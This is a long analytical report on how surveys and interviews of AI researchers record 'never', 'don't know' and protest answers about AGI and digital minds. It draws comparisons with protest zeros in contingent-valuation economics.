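The reply shows that a panelist who expected stagnation could answer honestly, but the answer would look the same as one from somebody who expected exactly what the slow scenario described. Any three-point scale with no "less than this" option merges these two groups. Nobody can say how much the missing option changed the averages because, as Bouchard pointed out, measuring that would take at least two versions of the question. Whether the slow scenario described too much progress is a separate question, and people who thought AI had already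 passed it would probably disagree that it did. The author said the institute was testing the effects of wording in other parts of the survey.

A survey could easily include a lower option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four scenarios for 2030 developed by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. In the first, "Progress stalls", AI's capabilities stay largely unchanged after 2025.

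The question had another problem that affects disbelievers even more. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the report presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, shows that these are different quantities. A panelist who is certain that the rapid scenario won't come true by 2030, but expects 15% of the panel to vote for it, should answer 15%. A reader who takes that answer for a probability will think the panelist gives rapid progress a real chance, and the results won't show that the panelist had ruled it out.

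Panelists probably didn't all read the question the same way. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal reports that one experienced forecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some of the answers may therefore be real probabilities, but nobody can tell which.

The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. It wants to score its panelists' accuracy, and it can count votes in 2030 even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the main findings rest on several kinds of evidence and don't depend on this question, which was one of 18. Titotal accepted that some questions need to be scoreable, but suggested also asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario.

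In the survey wave it reported in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the rapid scenario would arrive. In the same wave, it asked separately for the chance that AGI would arrive and the expected date, so panelists could express doubt and still give a year. Maria's figures come from these AGI questions.

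## Interviews in which AI researchers explained why AGI will not happen

An interviewer can ask people why they answered "never" and argue with them, which isn't possible with a form. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers and asked whether they thought AGI would ever arrive. About ten years earlier, Alexander Kruel had emailed similar questions to experts for the community blog LessWrong.

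### How Gates put the question

Gates picked 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. Gates told invitees that the study was about how active researchers "perceive AI and the future of the field", and didn't mention AI safety. Sceptics therefore had less reason to decline than they did with Müller and Bostrom's survey. The response rate was still very low, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

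The participants' median age was about 30, and 38 of them were PhD students, so they had far less experience than the AAAI fellows whom Etzioni polled.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with the benefits and risks of AI, then asked what the world would look like in at least 50 years. Gates gave a long introduction before asking about AGI. They described very general systems, "perhaps with the cognitive capabilities to replace all current human jobs", such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist. They recalled the progress since 2012, up to the language model GPT-3, and the money and talent going into the field. They said more of the same might be enough, or researchers might need a new paradigm. Gates then asked, "do you think this will ever happen, and if so when?"

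An ordinary "when" question presupposes that AGI will happen, which makes "never" an awkward reply. The words "ever" and "if so" remove that presupposition, although Gates (2022), in a later talk about the project, shortened the question to "When do you think we'll get AGI", which restores the presupposition. The introduction in the interviews was not neutral, however, because it made a short case that AGI will happen just before interviewees answered.

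### Thirty people who said it won't happen

An assistant read the transcripts and labelled most of the answers, while Gates helped and made occasional corrections. One person could get several labels. On the question of whether AGI will happen, the labels divide the group like this:

| Said during the interview | People | Share of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| only that it will happen | 64 | 66% |
| both that it will and that it won't | 9 | 9% |
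| only that it won't happen | 21 | 22% |
| neither | 3 | 3% |

The project's summary gives 75% for "will happen" and 22% for "never", counting the nine people with both labels under "will happen". Counting them under "never" instead would give 66% and 31%. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who sees only the 22% won't know that nearly a third of the researchers said at some point that AGI won't happen.

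Even 22% is much higher than the 4% of Müller and Bostrom's replies that had "never" in the 50% row. Replacing people in all jobs is harder than doing most professions, and it is easy to answer "no" when asked directly whether something will ever happen. The two groups of researchers were also very different.

Twenty of the 97 gave a very wide range of dates because they were very uncertain, and none of these 20 was among the 30 who said "won't happen". This suggests that people with no real estimate did not usually say "never" when they could explain themselves. The evidence is modest, because the assistant may have been reluctant to give one rambling answer both labels.

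The labelling has other weaknesses. It was "somewhat haphazard", according to the project's own account. The labellers knew whose answers they were reading, and Gates did not check all the labels. But 83 of the researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts, so somebody else could relabel most of the interviews.

### How firm a spoken "never" is

The nine people who said both things gave these dates:

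- more than 200 years from now: 4
- 50 to 200 years from now: 3
- less than 50 years from now: 2

Of the 30 people who said AGI won't happen, 9 also said when it might. With only 30 people, the true share among similar researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Even 15% would be a problem for surveys, which normally record only a person's first answer.

Some of the nine probably changed their minds. The project's analysts checked the order of the statements for four of them, and each time the date came after the "never". The analysts also had the impression that people who had never thought about AGI before were more likely to revise their answers. Gates found that most interviewees hadn't thought about the world 50 years ahead. A "never" from such a person may be sincere, but it's a first reaction rather than a considered judgment.

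If they did change their minds, it may have been because of Gates, who believes that AGI is likely within our lifetimes and often argued back. When people said that machines could never have human creativity, for example, Gates replied that evolution had made humans, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), which introduces 11 of the interviews, Gates compares the work to therapy and says that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects how open the discussion is, however good the arguments are. A friendly researcher who is being paid for an hour's conversation might say "well, maybe in 200 years" out of politeness.

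Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 42 of the 82 who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The email didn't ask which beliefs, so the effect may have had nothing to do with dates.

A person can also get both labels without changing their mind. "It won't happen, and if it does, it'll take more than 200 years" is a consistent answer that contains a denial and a date. Someone who thinks AGI is 40% likely could also consistently say that it won't happen and, when pressed, say when they would expect it. The four people who gave dates beyond 200 years might have meant something like this, or they might have said "never" for emphasis.

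The two who gave dates under 50 years are more likely to have been persuaded, or to have been talking about two different things, than to have been exaggerating, since nobody calls 40 years "never" for effect. "AGI" was loosely defined in these interviews, so somebody might deny that a machine will ever run a company and, ten minutes later, give a date for a machine that can do most office work.

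The other 21 never gave a date, but this doesn't prove that they were certain. Gates was the only interviewer and decided how far to press each person. Gates tended not to ask people who thought AGI would never happen whether they would work on the safety of advanced AI, to avoid frustrating them. Gates also tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if it seemed very unlikely that they had, so the 58 who answered that question were not a fair sample of the 97. Of those 58, 24 said they had changed their minds about something.

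Still, the analysts thought that "never" often came with a markedly different worldview. Computer vision researchers were somewhat more likely than others to say that AGI won't happen (a correlation of 0.33), which weakly supports this view. If people mostly used "never" carelessly, it should be equally common in every field. But the analysts tested hundreds of correlations, and a few would look this strong by chance.

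### The reasons they gave

The people who thought AGI would never happen most often explained that they couldn't see it coming from current progress. Gates's talk describes a range of other reasons and doubts, some of which may also have come from people who did expect AGI eventually:

| Reason or doubt | Meaning of "never" that it fits best |
|---|---|
| Current progress doesn't point to it, or is too slow | considered or emphatic "never", or having no estimate |
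| People would notice the danger and stop the work | considered "never": possible, but nobody will finish it |
| Human biology is special, and people can't make something smarter than themselves | considered "never": impossible |
| Machines can't have human creativity | considered "never": impossible |
| AI would need a body, and perhaps a childhood like ours | a condition, so possibly just a late date |
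| Deep learning isn't enough, so the field needs a new paradigm | a condition, so possibly just a late date |
| We must first fully understand the brain | a condition, so possibly just a late date |

None of these explanations is a protest against the question, though people who dislike such questions probably ignored the interview invitation. Many researchers complained about public fears of a "Terminator", but they were criticizing the press, and this doesn't show what they expected from AI.

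Some researchers wanted to talk about consciousness, and Gates tried to steer them away because unconscious AI could be dangerous too. This made sense for a project about risk, but it may have lost evidence about what researchers mean by "never". Someone like Tomas, who says "never" because he thinks real intelligence requires consciousness, might have given a date if he had first explained this and Gates had then asked only about jobs.

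The most common reason, "I can't see it based on current progress", is also the hardest to interpret. The speaker may have studied the methods and concluded that they won't lead to AGI, or may only have seen no evidence of a path from GPT-3 to an AI chief executive. Someone in the second position might do better to suspend judgment, but the interviewers asked for a yes or a no.

A reader of one transcript could easily have mistaken doubts about existing tools for a "never" if Gates had moved on after the interviewee's first reply. The interviewee said that existing tools for images and language break down once people push them beyond their usual uses, and that success in limited domains "does not mean that they have scaled to a general AI". That reply covered only the tools of 2022, although the question was about all of the future. The interviewee then asked what the second half of the question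 had been, and Gates replied that it was just whether we will ever get such general systems.

A "never" based on current progress also goes out of date faster than one based on the belief that human biology is special or that people would stop the work in time, because it depends more on what the latest models can do. Gates finished the interviews on March 4, 2022, and in the June talk cited the new models of April and May as evidence that larger systems kept improving. Some interviewees hadn't known what the systems of early 2022 could do. AI has advanced enormously since then, so many of the researchers who gave this reason might answer differently now. The 22% reflects opinion in early 2022, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the share of researchers who say "never" today.

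Later interviews don't necessarily include researchers who think AGI will never happen. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews about how human-level AI will play out, all with experts on AI safety. People who spend their careers preparing for advanced AI are unlikely to think it will never exist.

### Kruel's email interviews

Kruel asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, as Müller and Bostrom did soon afterwards, but his experts could write whatever they liked. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 of them. Only 20 gave all three years, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Many of the others explained under their own names what was wrong with the question.

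Kruel chose researchers unsystematically, writing to those who were well known or whom he found through web searches and readers' suggestions, so the answers can't show how common any view was. They are useful because he changed the wording of his question. He first asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", and later about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The final version, which Gyrodiot (2020) reproduces in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, adds "(or better, perhaps unevenly)", after a reader pointed out that experts were objecting, with good reason, to the idea of a machine that matches people in every ability at once.

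Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, was asked the first version of the question. He replied that he didn't consider it answerable, because intelligence, unlike the sea, is too complex to have levels. He wrote that machines are already superhuman in some ways and simply non-human in others. But he said his answer would be "never" if "human-level" meant an accurate copy of a human being or a human personality, like the computer HAL in the film *2001*.

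His reasons were that such a machine is probably close to impossible, that it wouldn't be useful, and above all that nobody needs one, because there is no shortage of people. In the same reply he predicted that a self-driving car would probably drive far better than any human.

So Hayes rejects the concept Kruel asked about and gives a considered "never" for a different one. We can't infer from his "never" when he expects machines to do most human jobs, and he might well have given a year for that. If he had been given a survey with a "never" box and no space for comments, he might have ticked the box, and nobody would have known that he meant artificial people.

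Hayes also answered "zero" to two of Kruel's other questions. One was about human extinction from badly designed AI, and AI Impacts quotes his comment that "the whole idea is ludicrous". The other was about a human-level AI improving itself into a vastly superhuman one. Bishop's "zero" had followed from his "never", but Hayes had a separate reason. He thought that learning makes machines, like people, better informed but not more intelligent.

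### What happened when Kruel changed the question

William Uther answered both an old and a new set of questions, in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3* (2012). He gave no years for human-level machine intelligence, because the question treats intelligence as a single quantity. Robots could already drive about as well as people, he said, but couldn't clean up a child's messy bedroom. (He added that children can't either.)

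One of the new questions was whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research, or whether people would always play an important role. Uther said a question about automated science was much clearer than one about human-level AI. He thought machines would take over the simpler tasks while people moved to higher levels of abstraction, but that there would always be "a role for humans in scientific research".

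Uther had rejected the concept, but he therefore did make a prediction when the question was clearer, though he did not give a date. He predicted that humans will always have a role in science, which is another kind of "never" because it means that machines will never do all of science without them. The role he had in mind was fairly small, like that of the managers who decide which research to fund.

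Laurent Orseau, asked a similar question, answered "probably not" because he considered "always" a very strong word. He gave AI a 10% chance of vastly outperforming humans in all domains. The two men may have had similar views on science, but they would have given opposite answers on a form that offered only "always" and "not always".

Other experts limited their "never" to one milestone or one period. Monica Anderson was more optimistic than most about AI that is roughly as good as humans at science and the other listed subjects, and gave 2020, 2026 and 2034 as her years for it. When asked how hard it would then be to build something substantially better, she took "better" to mean predicting everyday events significantly better than people do, and answered "never" because she considered the world too complex to predict.

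John Tromp expected computers to master only well-defined, specialised tasks in his lifetime, which he took to mean about the next 40 years. He refused to predict anything beyond that.

Pei Wang answered one forecasting question and rejected another. He gave 2020, 2030 and 2050 as his rough estimates for AI as good as humans at the listed subjects. When Kruel asked for the probability that self-modifying AI would cause human extinction, Wang replied that it made little sense to talk about "probability" here, unless one dropped its mathematical meaning. He added that AI, like every major scientific result, could lead to human extinction, so his refusal did not mean zero. He objected only to putting a number on that event, and an analyst who saw only this refusal could not have inferred whether or when he expected AI to succeed.

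### Eleven experts who declined

Kruel also published, without names, the replies of 11 experts who either did not answer his questions or did not want their answers in public. None of them says that human-level AI will never happen:

- Three said that they lacked the expertise or preferred not to speculate. One of these, who was "unwilling to express publicly any firm opinion", might be more forthcoming in a bar.
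- Two said that human-level AI isn't a single thing that one can date.
- Two could not or would not answer in public, one of them because of an employer's rules.
- One called speculation about AI a waste of time.
- Three gave little or no explanation.

The expert who called it a waste of time came closest to saying "never", but attached a condition. This person thought that the field was at an impasse and would stay there until somebody comparable to Newton or Einstein had a new idea. The expert left any timeline to science fiction writers.

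One of the two experts who objected to the concept said that nobody can usefully estimate a date, but thought human-level AI was a good long-term research goal. The other said an honest answer would take "a little essay", because AI had already reached human level by some measures and was still far from it by others. This expert predicted that Kruel would get simple answers from some people and find them "confusing or confused".

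## Surveys that separate "never" from "don't know" and "badly posed question"

Kruel's experts could explain by email why they wouldn't give a date. Most surveyors don't have time to read hundreds of emails, but they can list the common objections as answer options and count how many people choose each one.

### "Ill-posed" and "insufficiently informed"

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, presented 32 statements to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral answer, because the researchers wanted people to work out where they stood. People who couldn't take a side had three other options:

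- "Insufficiently informed on the issue" was for people who didn't understand the statement or its subject well enough to form an opinion.
- "Question is ill-posed" was for people who rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, or who thought the statement had no coherent interpretation.
- "Prefer not to say" was for people who weren't comfortable with any of the other answers.

The first option suits many people who would otherwise refuse to guess, the second suits those who reject the concept, and some protesters might choose the third. The instructions invited anyone who chose "ill-posed" or "prefer not to say" to explain why in a comment box, which works as a follow-up question.

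The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. The three extra options together made up less than 20% of the answers to each statement, and less than 10% for three-quarters of them. "Insufficiently informed" was the most common of the three.

Two statements mentioned AGI. Of the people who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. For these statements, Michael and colleagues use only a chart to show how many people chose each extra option. Disagreeing with either statement doesn't amount to answering "never", since a researcher might, for example, expect AGI to come from a completely different method.

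The statements about language understanding come closer to a "never" question. One was that some model trained only on text "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Because the statement sets no limit on the data, the computing power or the date, disagreeing with it amounts to saying that text-only models will never understand language. Of the people who took a side, 49% disagreed. When the model could also learn from images and other kinds of data, 33% disagreed. Each of the statements about understanding was called ill-posed by 3–5% of respondents, or roughly 10 to 16 people. So at least five times as many people disagreed with each of these two statements as called it ill-posed.

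This comparison probably understates how many people objected to the concept. The survey did not define "understand" or "AGI" and asked respondents to use whichever definition they thought the NLP community should use. Many complained that this made the questions about understanding harder. But people with firm views about what "understand" means could apply their own definition and disagree, so they had little reason to call the question ill-posed. Tomas, the imaginary respondent who believes that real intelligence requires consciousness, would probably have done the same, and his objection to the concept would then look like an ordinary denial.

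A survey at a 2011 conference on AGI also let people use their own definition, but offered none of the extra options. Respondents picked a period for the arrival of AGI, "however I define it", from a list that ended in "Never". According to AI Impacts, nobody skipped the question, but many of the comments criticised the survey's structure and suggested more or different options. Some people may therefore have answered without finding an option that fitted.

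The NLP options also leave a gap, because "insufficiently informed" doesn't describe someone who has studied AGI for 20 years and concluded that nobody can tell whether it will arrive. The 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, separates respondents who are undecided from those who find the question unclear and those who think there is no fact of the matter. (Michael and colleagues modelled their survey on the PhilPapers series.) "No fact of the matter" would suit Rosa's example of whether Alice likes porridge, since the question itself is clear. In questions about dates, Japan's national technology foresight surveys let experts answer either that a technology "will not be realised" or that they don't know.

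Even when a survey offers separate options, analysts can merge them. To calculate how opinions on different statements were related, Michael and colleagues counted all three extra answers as halfway between "weakly disagree" and "weakly agree". They acknowledged that such answers may not lie in between, and found nearly identical results when they left them out. How analysts treat these answers might matter more in a survey where they made up a quarter of the total.

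### A middle answer and a "don't know"

In June and July 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 AI researchers whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". They didn't define AGI either. The answers were:

- agree or strongly agree: 51%
- neither: 25%
- disagree or strongly disagree: 24%

The 24% is close to the share of AAAI fellows who answered "never" to Etzioni, but someone can disagree that AGI is inevitable and still think it likely. Maria, who gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving, should disagree, and so should someone who expects AGI by 2040 but thinks governments could still stop it.

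The 25% who answered "neither" are even harder to interpret. Some may have had no opinion, and others may have thought the term "AGI" was too vague to answer about. Still others may have expected AGI but been unsure about calling it "inevitable". The NLP survey's extra options would have separated at least the first two groups.

When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, 10% of the people who doubted that AGI was inevitable mentioned hype, compared with 2% of those who thought it was. Some of the doubt may therefore be a reaction to the way people talk about AGI. However, most of the doubters named something else, and people can dislike hype because they have thought about AGI and concluded that it won't happen.

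O'Donovan and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for asking researchers for predictions, which they say hides the uncertainty and diversity of opinion that are normal in science. Their open question about worries drew a great variety of opinions. But their statement about AGI hides more uncertainty than asking for a probability would, because a researcher who gives AGI a 5% chance and one who gives it an 80% chance can both disagree that it's inevitable.

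In autumn 2023, the research centre Imagining the Digital Future surveyed 231 experts and offered a plain "don't know" option. Asked how likely it was that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, 45% said likely, 49% said unlikely, and 6%, or about 14 people, said they didn't know. Asked whether AGI could ever pose an existential risk to humanity, 5% said they didn't know.

These percentages suggest that few experts lack an opinion, but they exclude everyone who skipped the questions. The 231 were among the 328 people who answered at least one question in the wider study, so 97 gave no answer about AGI, about seven times the number who said they didn't know whether scientists would agree by 2040. Some of the 97 may have skipped the questions because they were short of time, and others because they had no opinion.

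### A separate place for the wish

A survey can also ask what people want separately from what they expect. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when we should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research. The options ranged from "as fast as possible" to "We should never build AGI", which 7% chose.

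The people who chose "never" were expressing a wish that AGI never be built, not predicting that it won't be. They tended to disagree that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, with an average rating of 1.8 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4. Those who chose "never" therefore seem to have been worried about how powerful AGI would be, which suggests they thought it was possible. If a survey had asked only when AGI will arrive, some of them might have chosen "never" to express the same wish.

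*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI systems that can have experiences, such as seeing something or feeling pain. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build such systems, compared with 17% of the AI researchers. The public also thought it more likely than the researchers did that such systems will never exist. Disapproval and forecasts may influence each other, but the survey asked about them separately, so respondents did not have to use their forecasts to express disapproval.

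### The probability of never as a number

When asked directly for the probability that AI with subjective experience will never exist, AI researchers gave a median of 10% and the public gave 25%. The means were higher, at about 29% for researchers and 37% for the public.

These numbers show how much doubt each person has, which a tick doesn't. On the Müller–Bostrom form, someone who gives "never" a 25% chance ticks the same single box as someone who gives it 45%, and someone who gives it 10% ticks none. On the AI@50 list, the people at 10% and 25% would probably both choose a date, so the results wouldn't show their doubts.

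People tick "never" only if their doubts are above some threshold, so counting ticks can also miss doubts that are small but widespread. Suppose that in one group of 100 researchers, everyone gives "never" a 10% probability. In a second group, 10 are certain the event will never happen and 90 are certain it will. The average probability of "never" is 10% in both groups, but on the Müller–Bostrom form the first group would produce no "never" ticks, while the second would produce 10 in every row.

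The AI researchers in the survey were somewhere between these two extremes. Half of them gave "never" a probability of 10% or less. For the mean of the whole group to reach 28.67%, the other half must have averaged at least 47%:

(10% + 47.34%) ÷ 2 = 28.67%

So many researchers had small doubts, while a sizeable minority had large ones. Neither the median nor the mean shows this on its own.

The survey also asked when such systems would exist, and some respondents got a fixed-probability question with no "never" option. Anyone who gave "never" more than a 10% probability could not truthfully give a date for the 90% chance. The public's median probability for "never" was 25%, so this would have affected at least half of the public, assuming those who got this question had the same doubts as everyone else.

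They entered years anyway. Oddly, the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075, earlier than the AI researchers' 2100, even though the public had more doubt that such AI will ever exist. The paper warns that the missing option may have made these dates earlier and less reliable.

### How much of the doubt is "never"

Other respondents got fixed-year questions, including one about 2100. Together with the separate question about "never", their answers show how much of the remaining probability is "later" and how much is "never". On average, the AI researchers gave a 61% chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2100 and a 29% chance that it never will, which leaves 10% for a later date. (This uses means, because medians don't generally add up to 100%.)

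*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) put similar questions to 67 participants in February and March 2025, including researchers in AI and philosophy and professional forecasters. It defined a "digital mind" as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare (for having a life that goes well or badly) at least roughly as great as a typical human's. The survey asked for the probability that digital minds will ever be created, so the probability of "never" is 100% minus the answer.

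| Average probability | AI researchers, 2024 | US public, 2024 | Digital minds survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists by 2100 | 61% | 58% | 63% |
| First exists after 2100 | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Never exists | 29% | 37% | 29% |

In all three groups, most of the probability assigned to such AI not existing by 2100 was for it never existing. Fitting a curve that must eventually reach 100%, as Grace and colleagues did for HLMI, would turn all of that "never" probability into late arrival dates.

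The two expert groups gave the same average probability of never, but their individual answers were distributed differently. Moderate doubt was more typical in the digital minds survey, where the median probability of never was 27%, compared with 10% among the AI researchers, and only 8 of the 66 people who answered put it above 50%. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important, so the matching averages may be a coincidence.

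### Impossible, or possible but never built

Caviola and Saad asked about possibility and creation separately. The participants gave an average probability of 86.4% that digital minds are possible in principle, and 70.7% that anyone will ever create one. A digital mind that exists must also be possible, so the average probability of never splits into two parts:

- impossible: 100% − 86.4% = 13.6%
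- possible but never created: 86.4% − 70.7% = 15.7%

Slightly more than half of the probability participants gave to "never" came from the belief that digital minds could exist but that nobody will make them. Participants suggested that making them might be too difficult, that people might decide against it for ethical reasons, or that regulation might prevent it. The barrier they mentioned most often when discussing dates was a catastrophe, such as human extinction, happening first.

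That last reason makes these figures hard to compare with those from other surveys. Someone who expects digital minds unless humanity destroys itself first might give "never" a 20% probability in Caviola and Saad's survey, but nearly zero in a survey like Müller and Bostrom's, which rules out major disruptions to science.

Asking for a number doesn't get rid of objections to the concept either. In the comments on whether digital minds are possible, at least one participant suggested that there is no fact of the matter, or that the usual way of thinking about it is defective. Participants also pointed out that the question didn't specify what kind of possibility it meant, since something can be logically possible but ruled out by the laws of nature. Still, 66 of the 67 participants entered a probability, so the averages almost certainly include numbers from people who had doubts about the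 question.

People who have no idea can also enter a number, perhaps 50%. The 2024 survey asked people how confident they were in their own forecasts. The median was 51% for AI researchers and 52% for the public, on a scale where 50% meant "somewhat confident". A single mean combines the probabilities of "never" given by confident and unconfident people, but an analyst with the individual answers could compare them.

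### Applying these rates to other surveys

Between 3% and 5% of NLP researchers called the questions about understanding ill-posed, and 5–6% of another group of experts said they didn't know. Using these figures to correct older surveys requires assuming that similar shares of any expert group would reject the concept or have no opinion, and that all of them would choose "never" if they had no better option. If 5% rejected the concept and another 6% had no opinion, they would account for about 9 of the 20 "never" answers among Etzioni's 80 fellows, leaving 11 as real forecasts.

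The same assumption fails for Müller and Bostrom's survey. If such people sent 11% of the 170 replies, about 19 replies should have had "never" ticked even in the 10% row, but only 2 did. Either such people were much rarer in that survey, or most of them entered a year or left the question blank. In the second case, the correction for Etzioni's poll is also too large, unless his fellows behaved differently.

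The share of "don't know" answers also depends on who responds. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with the British public on which data AI companies should be allowed to use for training. 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the public. Among experts, the share probably also varies with how much they know about the subject. Michael and colleagues found that many respondents felt they didn't know enough to judge whether NLP funding would collapse or whether whole areas of research were on the wrong track.

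The event a survey asks about matters even more. A 29% average probability that AI will never have subjective experience can't be used to estimate the probability that it will never do most human jobs. Tomas would enter 100% for the question about experience and perhaps 5% for the one about jobs.

When NLP researchers had the option of calling a statement ill-posed, they disagreed with it much more often than they used that option, and people who had to state a probability often gave "never" a substantial one. Sincere doubt therefore probably accounts for a large share of the "never" answers on forms like Etzioni's, though nobody can say how large. To measure it, a surveyor could randomly split a group of experts in half and ask both halves the same question, but offer "don't know" and "ill-posed" to only one half. If fewer people in that half chose "never", the difference would show roughly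 how many of the other half's "nevers" came from people who would have preferred one of the extra options.

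## How other fields detect protest answers and hidden "don't know" answers

Economists ran an experiment of this kind in 1993, using a question about oil spills. They had long argued about survey respondents who say they would pay nothing to protect nature, because that answer can mean either that the respondent doesn't care or that the respondent objects to the question. Health researchers, demographers and pollsters have similar problems, and some of their methods would also work on "never" answers.

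### Paying nothing as a protest

Someone in Ohio who never plans to visit Alaska may still be glad that its beaches are clean, and would lose something if oil covered them. That loss has no market price, so economists ask people how much they would pay to prevent it, a method called contingent valuation. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to decide whether to rely on the answers when assessing the damage from oil spills, so it asked a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow for advice.

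A protest zero is an answer of $0 from someone who values the thing but objects to paying for it, or to the survey. To find these answers, economists ask people why they would pay nothing. In a survey described in *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 of 645 people did not want to contribute to a fund for threatened birds. Of these, 131 said they couldn't afford it and 112 said they already gave to another cause. The researchers counted both reasons as real zeros. Someone who loves birds but has no money to spare is a real zero because economists measure value by what a person would give up. About three-quarters of the 353 gave reasons that counted as real zeros. Another 39 people said they wouldn't donate to any such fund, which is closer to a protest.

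A German survey found almost no real zeros, meaning people who would pay nothing because they didn't value what was on offer. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 people how much extra they would pay for eggs and meat if farms treated animals better. For example, one question asked how much they would add to the €1.32 price of six eggs if farms raised male chicks instead of killing them on their first day. Hardly any of the people who offered nothing said this was because animal welfare was "no goal for me". (The paper gives three different figures for their share, from 0.4% to 5.2%.) Many more said that animal welfare was a moral question that money can't regulate, or that the government should deal with it.

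The German list of reasons did not include "I can't afford it", the most common reason in Australia, though hardly anyone wrote it in the free-text box. People may also find it easier to tell a researcher that they are short of money than that they don't care about animals. A follow-up question gives better evidence than a zero alone, but respondents can still choose the reason that sounds best.

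Frey and Pirscher also asked nearly everyone for a reason, including people who had named a price. Only 8.7% of the sample offered zero and gave a protest reason, but 32.3% gave a protest reason whatever they had offered to pay. So roughly three-quarters of the protesters had named a positive amount, and a survey that asked only people who offered zero for their reasons would have missed them. In *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, Halstead, Luloff and Stevens also count invalid high bids as a form of protest.

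Economists use "protest" more broadly than this report does. The table compares some common reasons for paying nothing with similar reasons for answering "never" to a question about HLMI:

| Reason for paying nothing | Usual classification | Similar reason for answering "never" |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not care about this issue" | real zero | machines will never do most jobs (considered "never") |
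| "I cannot afford it" | real zero | none |
| somebody else should pay | protest | surveys should ask about AI's effects and not its date (protest answer) |
| money can't measure this | protest | intelligence doesn't come in levels (concept rejection) |
| "I need more information" | protest | nobody can know (refusal to guess) |

Frey and Pirscher counted "too difficult" and "I need more information" as protests, so some of their protesters may simply have had no figure in mind, and no objection. For another 3.8% of all answers, people explained that they had invented or guessed the number or had no special reason for it, which is more than the 2.7% they left blank.

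### The dispute over dropping protesters

Jorgensen, Syme and colleagues (1999) say in *Protest Responses in Contingent Valuation* that researchers routinely remove protest answers because they assume these don't show what people think the thing being valued is worth. Suppose 82 out of 100 people would pay an average of €10 for it and the other 18 answer zero in protest. The average is €8.20 with the zeros and €10 without them. But if the protesters actually value the thing at €20 each, the true average is €11.80, so both methods give too low a figure.

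Strazzera and Calia (1999), in *A Sample Selection Model for Protest Votes in Contingent Valuation Analyses*, warn that dropping protesters will bias the estimate unless their values are similar to everyone else's. Frey and Pirscher's protesters had lower incomes than the other respondents and were more likely to be women. Many people also wrote that they objected to paying for one improvement at a time but would pay a lot, around €10, for a guarantee that the animals were treated well in every way.

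In that survey, dropping the protest zeros raised the average premium from €2.89 to €3.09 for a kilo of pork from pigs with more space. Dropping unusually high answers changed the average much more, lowering it to €2.10. The typed "nevers" in AI Impacts' data are more like these high answers than the zeros, because a few of them can largely determine an average.

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, worried instead that dropping people might leave "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts" who no longer represented the public. Even in very good surveys, they wrote, at least 20% of the people selected don't respond. If researchers then remove 18% of those who did, the results cover at most about 66% of the people they set out to study (0.8 × 0.82).

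Economists also disagree about who counts as a protester. Jorgensen and colleagues explain that, on one view, this depends on whether the survey is meant to imitate a market or a referendum. Suppose someone refuses to pay for escort ships for oil tankers because the oil companies should pay. In a market, this refusal reveals little about how much the person values a clean coast, but in a referendum it rests on a good reason to vote against a tax, and the vote would still count. Jorgensen and colleagues add that the meaning of a protest may also change with what people are valuing and the format of the question, which makes it hard to write a general rule.

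*Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) compared 254 samples from 157 studies. On average, about 18% of answers were protests, and in one sample 59% were. Protests were more common when the survey proposed an entrance fee, but many other survey features made no significant difference. Most of the studies did not adequately report how they identified and handled protesters, so some of the variation between studies may come from the researchers' own rules.

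### Checking whether answers change when they should

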